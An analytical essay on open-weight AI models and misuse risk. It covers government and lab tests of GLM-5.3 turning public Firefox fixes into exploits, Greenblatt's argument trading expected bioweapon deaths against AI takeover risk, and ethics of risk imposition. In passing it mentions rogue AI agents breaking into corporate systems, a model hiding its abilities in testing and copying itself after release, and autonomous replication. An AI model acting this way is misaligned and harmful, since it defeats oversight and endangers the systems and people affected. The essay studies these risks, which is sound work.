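Testing is easier in computer security, because researchers can try a complete attack on their own machines. Open models have improved quickly in these tests. In August 2025, gpt-oss solved none of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes British government tests of GLM-5.2 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released in November 2025. Across the British tests, open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

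Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model often managed the early stages of long attacks but completed none. UK AISI, which ran the British tests, notes that it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The institute's simulated networks also had no active defenders.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai thought the model was dangerous enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security companies access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

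Epoch AI then tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack software that ordinary people use. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can see Mozilla's security fixes before most users receive them. Attackers can work out the flaw from the fix and use it against people whose browsers haven't been updated. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model only the information available when each version came out. GLM-5.3 broke into all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer.

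Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers had already spent more than $100,000 building a realistic test environment and running earlier trials, so a criminal starting from nothing would have needed more than $1,000. The researchers spent about as much again on Google Chrome and failed. For the most recent Firefox versions, the model needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

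Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which may be too slow against an attack that takes less than two days to prepare. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to release, and to get them to users faster. They used the model through hosting companies that could in principle have refused, but no safeguard stopped their experiments. They say they make no claim about whether open models will help attackers more than defenders overall.

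### Would an open Mythos have been manageable?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it said that the spread of hacking skills like the model's could have severe consequences, and it gave defenders early access. Rob Wiblin said it would be a disaster if criminals got hold of the model. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) returns to a claim he made a few weeks earlier in his newsletter, Interconnects, that these fears were exaggerated. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had accidentally become an open model.

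Anthropic's tests give some support to his comparison. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks on part of Google Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. In another test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into an attack with 20 minutes of human attention and about $20 of computing.

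But the release of GLM-5.3 in late August can't show what would have happened if Mythos had leaked in April. By August, some defenders had spent months using Mythos and other closed models to find and repair flaws. After an April leak, attackers would have had Mythos as early as those defenders did. A quiet September may therefore show that the delay worked, though Lambert took it to mean that the delay had hardly been necessary.

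On 30 October, after a wave of serious flaws had come to light, Lambert still largely stood by what he had written but was "nervous about it". He doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies write and maintain software, and he gave more credit to people who had warned of a period of instability without predicting collapse. He also pointed out that a working attack is only one part of doing harm, since an attacker who can break into Firefox still has to get people to visit the right web page.

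### What the October flaws show

People called that month "Black October". The flaws that contributed most to the name were in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and Lambert says the risks from AI hacking began to materialise with them. But they are weak evidence about open weights. *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, an October report from The Next Web, says that security researchers found the flaws in audits with models from OpenAI and Google, whose most capable models are closed, and reported them to the PHP developers to fix. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed*, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

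Closed models have also caused breaches directly. Harvard Gazette reports that in 2026 rogue agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems. The hackers CrowdStrike caught using DeepSeek's model are better evidence of what open models add, because investigators identified the model. Even in that case, the added harm depends on what the hackers would have achieved with a closed model or older tools.

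Once a flaw is public, however, anyone can use an open model to exploit it cheaply, and no company can block the request or close the account. Open models may therefore matter more for exploiting flaws in the days after defenders announce a fix than for finding them.

### Has hacking killed anyone?

Hacking kills people mostly by disrupting hospitals. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment, killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in American hospitals from 2016 to 2021. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later said that a long wait for test results had contributed to a patient's death.

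Criminals did not need an open AI model for any of this, and nobody has publicly traced a hospital death to one. If open models doubled the number of ransomware attacks on American hospitals, the 2023 estimate would imply roughly ten more deaths a year among Medicare patients. That would be serious, but small compared with the death toll of a pandemic. An attack that disabled thousands of hospitals or a power grid in winter could kill many more, and we can't estimate how likely that is from past ransomware deaths.

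### Misuse that nobody sees

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had misused Claude in ways related to biological weapons. CBS News explains that this came to light partly because Claude runs on a system that the company oversees. If those people had downloaded an open model instead, there would have been no record of their questions outside their own computers. Police might have found out from an informant or by searching a suspect's laptop, but otherwise they would not have known before an attack.

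Suppose ten groups a year seriously try to use open models to make a biological weapon, and the authorities have a 5 percent chance of discovering each one. In 60 percent of years they would discover none of them. A year without a recorded case is therefore unsurprising whether there were ten attempts or none, so it gives very little reason to think that open models are safe. It also gives no reason to think that secret attempts are common.

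The same difference in monitoring makes closed models look worse than they are when compared with open ones. Anthropic looks for misuse and publishes some of what it finds, so its models appear in records of misuse. A developer of open weights has no way of finding misuse, so it could truthfully say that it knows of none.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports that the closed models ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when investigators from the US Government Accountability Office prompted them. Someone who can get such help from a closed model gains less from an open one. But he has to get past the closed model's safeguards without attracting attention, and the company may report him, while someone running a downloaded model can ask as often as he likes.

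### Predictions about the first major attack

In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, in which Casper and several co-authors tried to work out how the first disaster might happen. The paper ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Casper described several of the group's expectations to the Harvard Gazette and defined a major event as a terrorist attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars' worth of damage.

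| Expectation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The attackers will use an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one | Investigators find that they relied on a well-safeguarded closed model |
| An open model may match the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026 | Independent tests in early 2027 still show a clear gap |
| Any harmful AI ability that can exist will eventually spread widely | A few closed developers keep such an ability to themselves for many years |

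The expectation about hacking skills is the best test, because it has a date and independent testers can check it. The expectation about attackers is less useful for judging open release, because it would come true with either an open model or a closed model with poor safeguards. After a disaster, almost any safeguards will look poor. To learn what open release added, investigators would have to find out which model the attackers used, what it contributed, and whether a closed model would have refused them.

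The definition also combines financial damage and deaths. A cyberattack that cost two billion dollars and hurt nobody would count as major, but a bombing that killed 40 people would not. An estimate of lethal harm should therefore count deaths separately.

Casper thinks something will eventually happen, and that the risks will be credible within months or a year or two, if they aren't already. This is too vague for a year without an attack to count against it, since a credible risk can go a long time without causing one.

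### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model's training data never included the dangerous science, removing its refusals would give a user much less help. Attempts to filter out this material have had mixed results. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several of its other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two did about equally well on biology tests, so the cuts achieved little.

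O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had more success with a more thorough attempt in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models from scratch after removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data. The models kept their other abilities, and even 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject did not fully restore the missing knowledge. But those models had only about 7 billion weights, some 400 times fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and they could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it with the question. Filtering may therefore hinder a beginner, who doesn't know what to look up, more than an expert who has the right papers.

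Data filtering seems to work less well for models that learn from DNA and proteins instead of text. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests on open models such as Evo 2, whose developers leave out data on dangerous pathogens. According to *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, further training could quickly recover the missing knowledge in some cases, and the models already contained signs of it.

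The main drawback of filtering is that it makes a model less useful to legitimate researchers. Casper points out that a model able to help with harmless virology experiments can probably help with harmful ones too, so a developer can't remove all the danger and keep all the usefulness. The developer also has to decide before training what to leave out, when it may not know which knowledge will prove dangerous. Vetted researchers could still use an unfiltered model through a closed service, though not on their own machines.

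### Capability, attempts and deaths

The strongest evidence is about capability. Open models can already break into up-to-date software in realistic tests, and removing their refusals takes few resources. In biology, they answer many expert questions well, but nobody has published a test showing that one can enable a beginner to build a working weapon. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes Guerra as saying in August that AI was advancing very fast in biology but had luckily not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

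People have tried to use AI to kill. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, says that lone attackers have used models to plan mass shootings and bombings, and that terrorist groups have used them in combat and daily operations. Casper mentions an attack in India in which people consulted models about making poisons such as ricin. These accounts don't show how many of the attempts involved open-weight models or would have gone ahead without AI.

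The most detailed evidence about deaths comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, who co-wrote the Belfer paper, interviewed 27 former members of the Islamist group Boko Haram and a rival faction. They told her they had used the major AI systems since 2023 to make bombs deadlier and to learn from failed attacks. In *the handler was the app*, the newsletter writer dexteringram retells one of their stories, about a commander who asked a chatbot how his fighters could jump motorcycles over the trenches around an army base. The fighters practised, made the jump and took the base.

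If these accounts are right, AI has very probably helped to kill people already, although former fighters can't say how many would have died without it. The weapons were ordinary, and the AI was mainly the big companies' own systems rather than downloaded weights. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorists' use of AI will keep growing gradually rather than bring a sudden revolution. Casper says there has been no major biological or chemical attack with AI so far. The lack of recorded cases is better evidence here than it is for smaller attacks, because an attack that killed hundreds of people would be very hard to hide. Open models may have added some deaths in smaller attacks, but nobody has counted them.

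## Whether expected deaths may be traded for larger benefits

Open models may so far have added few deaths, but Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has made a well-known argument for publishing models that would add many. In his June 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, the source of the figure of 100,000 expected deaths a year, he still thinks that publishing models that substantially help amateurs make biological weapons would probably do more good than harm. His argument is a good test of whether a supplier may accept deaths for a larger benefit because, unlike most defenders of open weights, he estimates how many there would be.

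### Greenblatt's argument

His reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. If developers publish models at this level, the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, will rise by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. The total cost will be about 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world in which such models stay closed and have good safeguards.
2. Ordinary benefits are too small to justify this. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that publishing the weights, rather than selling access to the same model, would make the world that much richer.
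3. Much larger dangers lie ahead. He puts the chance that AI systems will take control from humans at roughly 30 percent, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20 percent of humanity, averaged over the possible outcomes.
4. Open weights reduce those dangers. Researchers outside the AI companies can retrain an open model however they like, study it without its refusals and examine its inner workings. Open models also show the public what AI can do.
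5. So publishing will probably save more lives later than it costs now.

The two figures in the first step do not quite match. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of 30 million deaths gives 0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 with pandemics of that size requires a rise of about 0.33 points, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more". Other harms could make up the difference. Greenblatt mentions that a few pandemics kill far more people than most, and if the average pandemic killed 100 million, a rise of 0.1 points would be enough. He also mentions that one widely reported attack might inspire others, as happens with mass shootings. He says his estimate is close to those of relevant experts, but he doesn't show how he reached the total.

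GovAI made a similar estimate and got a lower figure. In its scenario, AI enables an extra 10 percent of people with a science or engineering degree to make a flu virus, and helps them plan an attack. Expected deaths from epidemics started by individuals or very small groups then rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a 90 percent range of 1,200 to 305,000. The estimate leaves out larger groups, states and other kinds of attack, so it doesn't contradict Greenblatt.

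The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, which most of the experts did not expect before 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025. These epidemics would have to kill about 8 million people on average for the 1.2-point increase to add 100,000 expected deaths a year. Greenblatt's figure is therefore plausible, but it could easily be ten times too high or a few times too low.

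### How small the benefit could be

A group of 100,000 people is about 0.0012 percent of the world's roughly 8.23 billion. If publishing the weights cut the risk of human extinction by 0.0012 percentage points, or 1 in 82,000, it would save as many lives in expectation as it would take in a year. Greenblatt thinks the danger is far larger than that. If AI will kill 20 percent of humanity on average, publishing has to prevent only about one in 16,000 of the expected deaths. If people not yet born also count, an even smaller reduction would be enough.

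The table shows how the result changes with the effect on extinction risk, counting only people alive today.

| Effect of publishing on the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved from extinction | Balance after 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.01 points | 823,000 | 723,000 saved |
| Falls by 0.0012 points | About 100,000 | About even |
| Falls by 0.0001 points | 8,000 | 92,000 lost |
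| Rises by 0.001 points | −82,000 | 182,000 lost |

Open weights could as easily raise the risk by 0.0012 points as lower it, and nobody can measure a change that small or even tell its direction. Greenblatt admits that he has not fully justified his view of the benefits, and that open weights might also help outsiders build more powerful AI, which he thinks is probably bad. His readers suggested other ways publishing could backfire. A dangerous model might hide its abilities during testing and start copying itself once its developer had published it. North Korea, which probably can't build a leading model, might be able to retrain one. And a pandemic might leave governments less able to make good decisions about AI just when they most needed to.

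The deaths would also recur, because nobody can recall the weights. If defences did not improve for five years, expected deaths would total 500,000, and extinction risk would have to fall by about 0.006 percentage points to offset them.

A reader of *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* on the EA Forum, a discussion site, compared the figure with the historical record. From 1900 to 2023, epidemics killed an average of 0.0287 percent of humanity a year. That would be 2.36 million people today, so 100,000 more would be an increase of about 4 percent. This comparison makes the number easier to picture but doesn't justify it, because the number of people who die from other causes doesn't excuse causing more deaths.

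### Do safety researchers need the largest models?

The most damaging objection came from one of Greenblatt's readers, who had looked for safety studies that used the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models and found hardly any. The reader found that researchers mostly used much smaller models, with 8 billion or 32 billion weights. If so, developers could publish only small models, which become dangerous later than large ones and are cheaper to filter, and still provide most of the research benefit. Greenblatt replied that researchers also used a model with 70 billion weights and would move on to larger ones. But he saw a substantial chance of further open models "basically not mattering".

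Another reader doubted the estimate of expected deaths, because terrorists rarely choose the plans that would kill the most people. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but thought his probabilities were low enough that a handful of slightly competent attempts would justify them.

He applied the argument to a real release two months later, when OpenAI published gpt-oss. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* (CBRN is short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), he guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation. His estimate would have been higher if other developers had not also been publishing models. He tentatively supported the release, but was reluctant to endorse it "because of the cost in lives". He also expected it to help Redwood's own research, which is some evidence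 that safety researchers want large open models but also gives him a stake in the release.

### Where Greenblatt would stop

Greenblatt does not campaign for publishing these models because, he says, it would mean "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also advises people who worry mainly about an AI takeover not to campaign against publication, partly because they would make enemies for little gain. Scott Alexander takes a similarly neutral position in Astral Codex Ten. Greenblatt would find a release unacceptable if the developer had not seriously tested for this danger. At a minimum, he wants developers to filter virology out of the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk to a half or a third of its level, and to push for better screening of DNA orders.

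He names several abilities that would probably make open weights harmful on balance. One is speeding up algorithmic progress (the discovery of better AI methods) by a factor of perhaps 1.5. Another is autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to new computers, keeps itself running and adapts without human help. He is less certain about a model that could greatly speed up research on new biological weapons.

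By his own estimates, even closed models had not reached the first of these levels in April 2026. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive but made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of that progress to better algorithms, so his figures imply that algorithmic progress was about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In July, the evaluation group METR (2026) agreed that the evidence of a speed-up was credible but found its size hard to judge. In METR's preliminary trial, AI agents trying to make a small language model train faster were better value than human experts only on budgets of up to about $3,000.

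Models have improved considerably since then. Open models trail closed ones by several months, so if closed models passed the first of these levels in autumn 2026, open ones might pass it in the first half of 2027. Replication is harder to assess. Rogue AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, which takes some of the same skills, but replication would also take the skills to stay there unnoticed and find enough computing power to keep running.

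Greenblatt does not return to open weights in his April post, but he writes that publicly available models, with their existing safeguards, had probably not more than doubled the risk of bioterrorism. If the baseline was near GovAI's 2,000 deaths a year, that is at most about 2,000 more. So in his view, the open models of that spring were probably still well short of the 100,000 deaths in his argument. He also thought that, without safeguards, the best models would give serious help to some amateurs, and open models are catching up with the best models.

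### Adding up lives

Suppose publishing a model would cause 100,000 deaths in expectation and prevent 800,000. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would normally tell the developer to publish. A death in an AI takeover is as bad as a death in a pandemic. The people who would die in the takeover have not consented to that either, and a developer that refuses to publish leaves them in danger.

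One common complaint about adding up expected deaths in this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, is that it leaves no room for special caution about disasters. Many people would rather accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies than a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty do, although the second has half the expected deaths. But such caution may favour Greenblatt, because the disaster he wants to prevent is far larger than the one he would risk.

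The other complaint is about fairness. Exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of death involves slightly fewer expected deaths than exposing a hundred people to a 1 percent chance each, but it seems much more unfair. This complaint doesn't count heavily against publishing a model either, because a pandemic would endanger almost everyone, though old people and countries with few hospitals would suffer more.

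It matters more that the developer is risking other people's lives. *Risk Ethics* points out that utilitarians see no moral difference between taking a risk yourself for some gain and exposing someone else to it for the same gain. Most people do see a difference. A scientist may try an experimental vaccine on herself, but she may not secretly give it to a stranger.

### Toast, revolvers and a river

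If people have a right not to be killed, they may also have a right not to be put at risk of death. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a risk must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. Any such right must have some exception, since otherwise nobody could drive through a town without the permission of everyone who lives there.

One answer is to set a threshold for the acceptable risk of death per person. If 100,000 deaths a year are averaged over everyone alive, the annual risk is about 1 in 82,000 per person, compared with about 1 in 7,000 for dying on the roads. Publishing would be acceptable under a threshold of 1 in 10,000 but not under one of 1 in 500,000.

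Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, explains why probability thresholds for acceptable risk don't work well. In one example, a man picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it. He spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger for fun. The chance of killing her is 1 in 600,000, but he has plainly wronged her. Making toast also carries a minute risk of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, yet nobody objects to it.

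Smith's other example is closer to publishing a model. A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river with a million people downstream, each of whom has a chance of one in a million. A threshold could permit the river and forbid the pond, yet using the river makes it about 63 percent likely that somebody comes to harm. With an open model, there are 8 billion people downstream, and the risk to each of them is about twelve times as high as in the river case. (The harms are also linked, because a single pandemic would cause most of them.)

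The philosopher David McCarthy drops the threshold. He thinks that every risk we impose on someone infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can justify it, just as you may take somebody's medicine without asking if you will otherwise die. Smith objects that this trivializes rights, because wanting toast would then be a good enough reason to infringe one. That is a fair criticism of how McCarthy's view handles trivial reasons, but a developer that publishes to prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths has a far stronger reason.

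McCarthy also thinks the man with the revolver is worse than the man with the toaster because he intends to impose a risk. Smith replies by imagining that the man's toaster is broken and someone offers him a slice of toast if he pulls the trigger. He now has no wish to endanger his neighbour and only wants the toast, but he is hardly any better. By the same reasoning, a developer that accepts many expected deaths for a small commercial gain can't excuse itself by saying that it never wanted anyone to die. (Double effect leads to the same conclusion through its test of proportionality.)

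Smith suggests also asking what would normally happen. A toaster kills a neighbour only if something goes wrong, but a loaded revolver can kill her while working as it should. It is hard to say which of these a published model resembles, because a model that explains how to make a virus is working properly, but very few of its users want to make one.

### Risks that make everyone safer

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a more useful account of why we may drive. You expose me to the danger of your car, and in return I may expose you to the danger of mine. More generally, he thinks we may expose a person to a risk if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

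People who never use AI get little from cheap open models, but they would share the benefit Greenblatt hopes for. If publishing a model raises everyone's chance of dying in a pandemic by 1 in 82,000 and lowers everyone's chance of dying in an AI takeover by 1 in 10,000, nearly everyone is safer. They are like the people locked in suitcases near the runaway trolley, who would all want you to push one suitcase because nobody knows who is in it. This is probably the best moral defence of Greenblatt's position. It partly answers the complaint that the victims neither consent nor benefit, because they might well have consented if asked, although they were not.

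But the people in the suitcases know the odds and have no reason to disagree about them, whereas experts disagree greatly about how likely an AI takeover is. Someone who thinks a takeover is fantasy would see the release as purely dangerous, and a woman of 85 may not expect to live long enough to benefit. Developers also could not compensate the victims' families, because at Greenblatt's values, 30 million deaths would cost $30 trillion to $300 trillion, far more than any company could pay or insure against.

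Governments sometimes impose lethal risks on people for the sake of a larger benefit. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which very occasionally paralyses a child who receives it. Where few people are immune, the virus can also spread, regain strength and paralyse people who never had the vaccine. Health ministries used the vaccine anyway because it prevented far more polio than it caused. But they could count the cases it caused and the cases it prevented, and many countries switched to an injected vaccine without live virus once polio had become rare. Developers have no comparable count of the lives that open weights save, and they may have a safer way to get much of the benefit.

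### Killing and enabling

A developer that publishes a model enables killings that somebody else carries out, and its plan does not need anyone to die. It would if the hoped-for public awareness came from the attacks themselves, but Greenblatt doesn't rely on that. If publishing counted as killing 100,000 people, anyone who thinks a parent may not kill a stranger for his heart would probably forbid it even to save 800,000, though some would allow it if the numbers were large enough. Barry and Øverland think people must give up less to avoid enabling harm than to avoid doing it. If they are right, enabling harm can be justified by smaller benefits than doing harm can.

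Suppose a laboratory keeps a deadly virus and believes that, if many more scientists studied it, they would find a vaccine that saved 800,000 people. It mails samples to anyone who asks, expecting that a terrorist will get one and kill 100,000. Most people would surely condemn this, although the laboratory kills no one itself and expects to save more people than die. I suspect the main reason is that it could have checked who was asking. If it had no way to check, and no other way to find the vaccine existed, many would hesitate to condemn it.

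So a constraint against killing seems to extend to enabling others to kill, but in a weaker form. It may allow a supplier to accept deaths that it cannot avoid in pursuing a much larger benefit, but it rules out deaths that the supplier could avoid while still getting most of that benefit.

### Giving researchers access without publishing

A developer could let vetted researchers retrain a closed model, turn off its refusals and examine its weights in a secure facility. This would give safety researchers much of what they want from open weights, and Greenblatt concedes that better access would make open weights substantially less beneficial.

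Whether restricted access saves more lives overall than publication depends on how much of the research it supports. Suppose that publishing a model would save 823,000 lives and cause 100,000 deaths, and that restricted access would cause 5,000 deaths because of leaks and dishonest researchers. Restricted access then saves more lives overall only if it provides more than about 88 percent of the benefit of publishing. If publishing would save only 165,000 lives, the threshold falls to about 42 percent. Someone who believes in a constraint on enabling would prefer restricted access even if it fell somewhat short of these thresholds, because far fewer people would die from something the developer had supplied.

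In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent, close to the starting level of 0.3 percent, if developers had to keep the most capable models closed and protect them against misuse, and DNA suppliers had to screen their customers and orders. The survey doesn't show how much of this reduction comes from keeping the weights closed. If Greenblatt is right that screening alone could remove most of the danger, governments could introduce it first and developers could release the weights afterwards.

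A company that restricts access to its model weights might turn away researchers who had embarrassed it, or make them wait months for permission. An independent body could choose the researchers, and companies could publish smaller models for everyone else. A closed facility would do less for public awareness than publishing the weights, although people can also learn what AI can do by using closed models. Until companies offer access on decent terms, Greenblatt's argument for publishing will remain stronger than it should be, and the companies that withhold weights are partly responsible for that.

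### An impartial decision

Greenblatt says it would be "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to publish a model with a reasonable chance of being this dangerous, unless an impartial and legitimate third party had made the decision. His example is a well-informed and representative citizens' assembly. A company that publishes gets customers and prestige, while strangers around the world bear most of the risk. Even an honest company is therefore badly placed to judge whether the exchange is fair.

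An assembly's decision would not have everyone's consent, but no decision about a worldwide risk could. Its members would at least be exposed to the danger themselves and have no stake in the profits. They would need to see confidential test results and hear from experts who disagreed with each other. An assembly chosen in one country would still be deciding for people in all the others, which is a good reason to include members from several countries.

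For now, developers usually make these decisions themselves. Z.ai acted responsibly when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3, but it also decided how long to wait.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers would publish too much even if every one of them cared only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, compare the problem to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everybody. If a release would in fact be harmful, and each of N developers independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe, then:

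chance that someone publishes = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each developer has a 10 percent chance of error, the chance of a harmful release is 10 percent with one developer, 41 percent with five, 65 percent with ten, and 88 percent with twenty.

The calculation assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. Ten developers that rely on the same misleading test are little more dangerous than one. The formula also applies only if the release is harmful. If the release is beneficial, having more developers helps, because it makes it more likely that somebody will go ahead.

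Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a real example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all kept it secret. The staff of an American magazine, The Progressive, then pieced the design together and published it, because they thought secrecy was keeping nuclear policy out of public hands. They may have been right, but nobody else had a say in the decision to publish, and nobody could reverse it.

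To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their evidence, or demand stronger evidence than they would if nobody else were able to act. They could also follow a shared rule, such as a majority vote, even if they still disagree. If ten developers voted and each had a 10 percent chance of error, the chance of six or more wrongly favouring publication would be only about 1 in 7,000. But if all ten had to agree, a single mistaken developer could block a beneficial release.

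It is less clear who should vote. A vote among developers would leave out nearly everyone a pandemic might kill, as well as companies that had decided not to build such models because they thought them too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether anyone who intends to go ahead regardless of the result deserves a vote.

National laws solve only part of the problem, because if every developer obeys its own government, the most permissive government sets the limit for the world. An agreement between the countries where the leading developers work would help more, and it could be useful without including every country.

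*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have done a great deal of good. Harriet Tubman helped enslaved people escape, and Oskar Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar objection, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. These are good reasons not to want conformity everywhere. But Tubman and Schindler were rescuing people from others who were wronging them, not exposing billions of strangers to a new danger. Even *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution.

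Scientists have managed this sort of restraint before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California. AI developers would find a similar pause much harder because they have more money at stake and are spread across rival countries. But a developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, whereas if it waits unnecessarily, it can still publish them next year and give safety researchers access to the model in the meantime.
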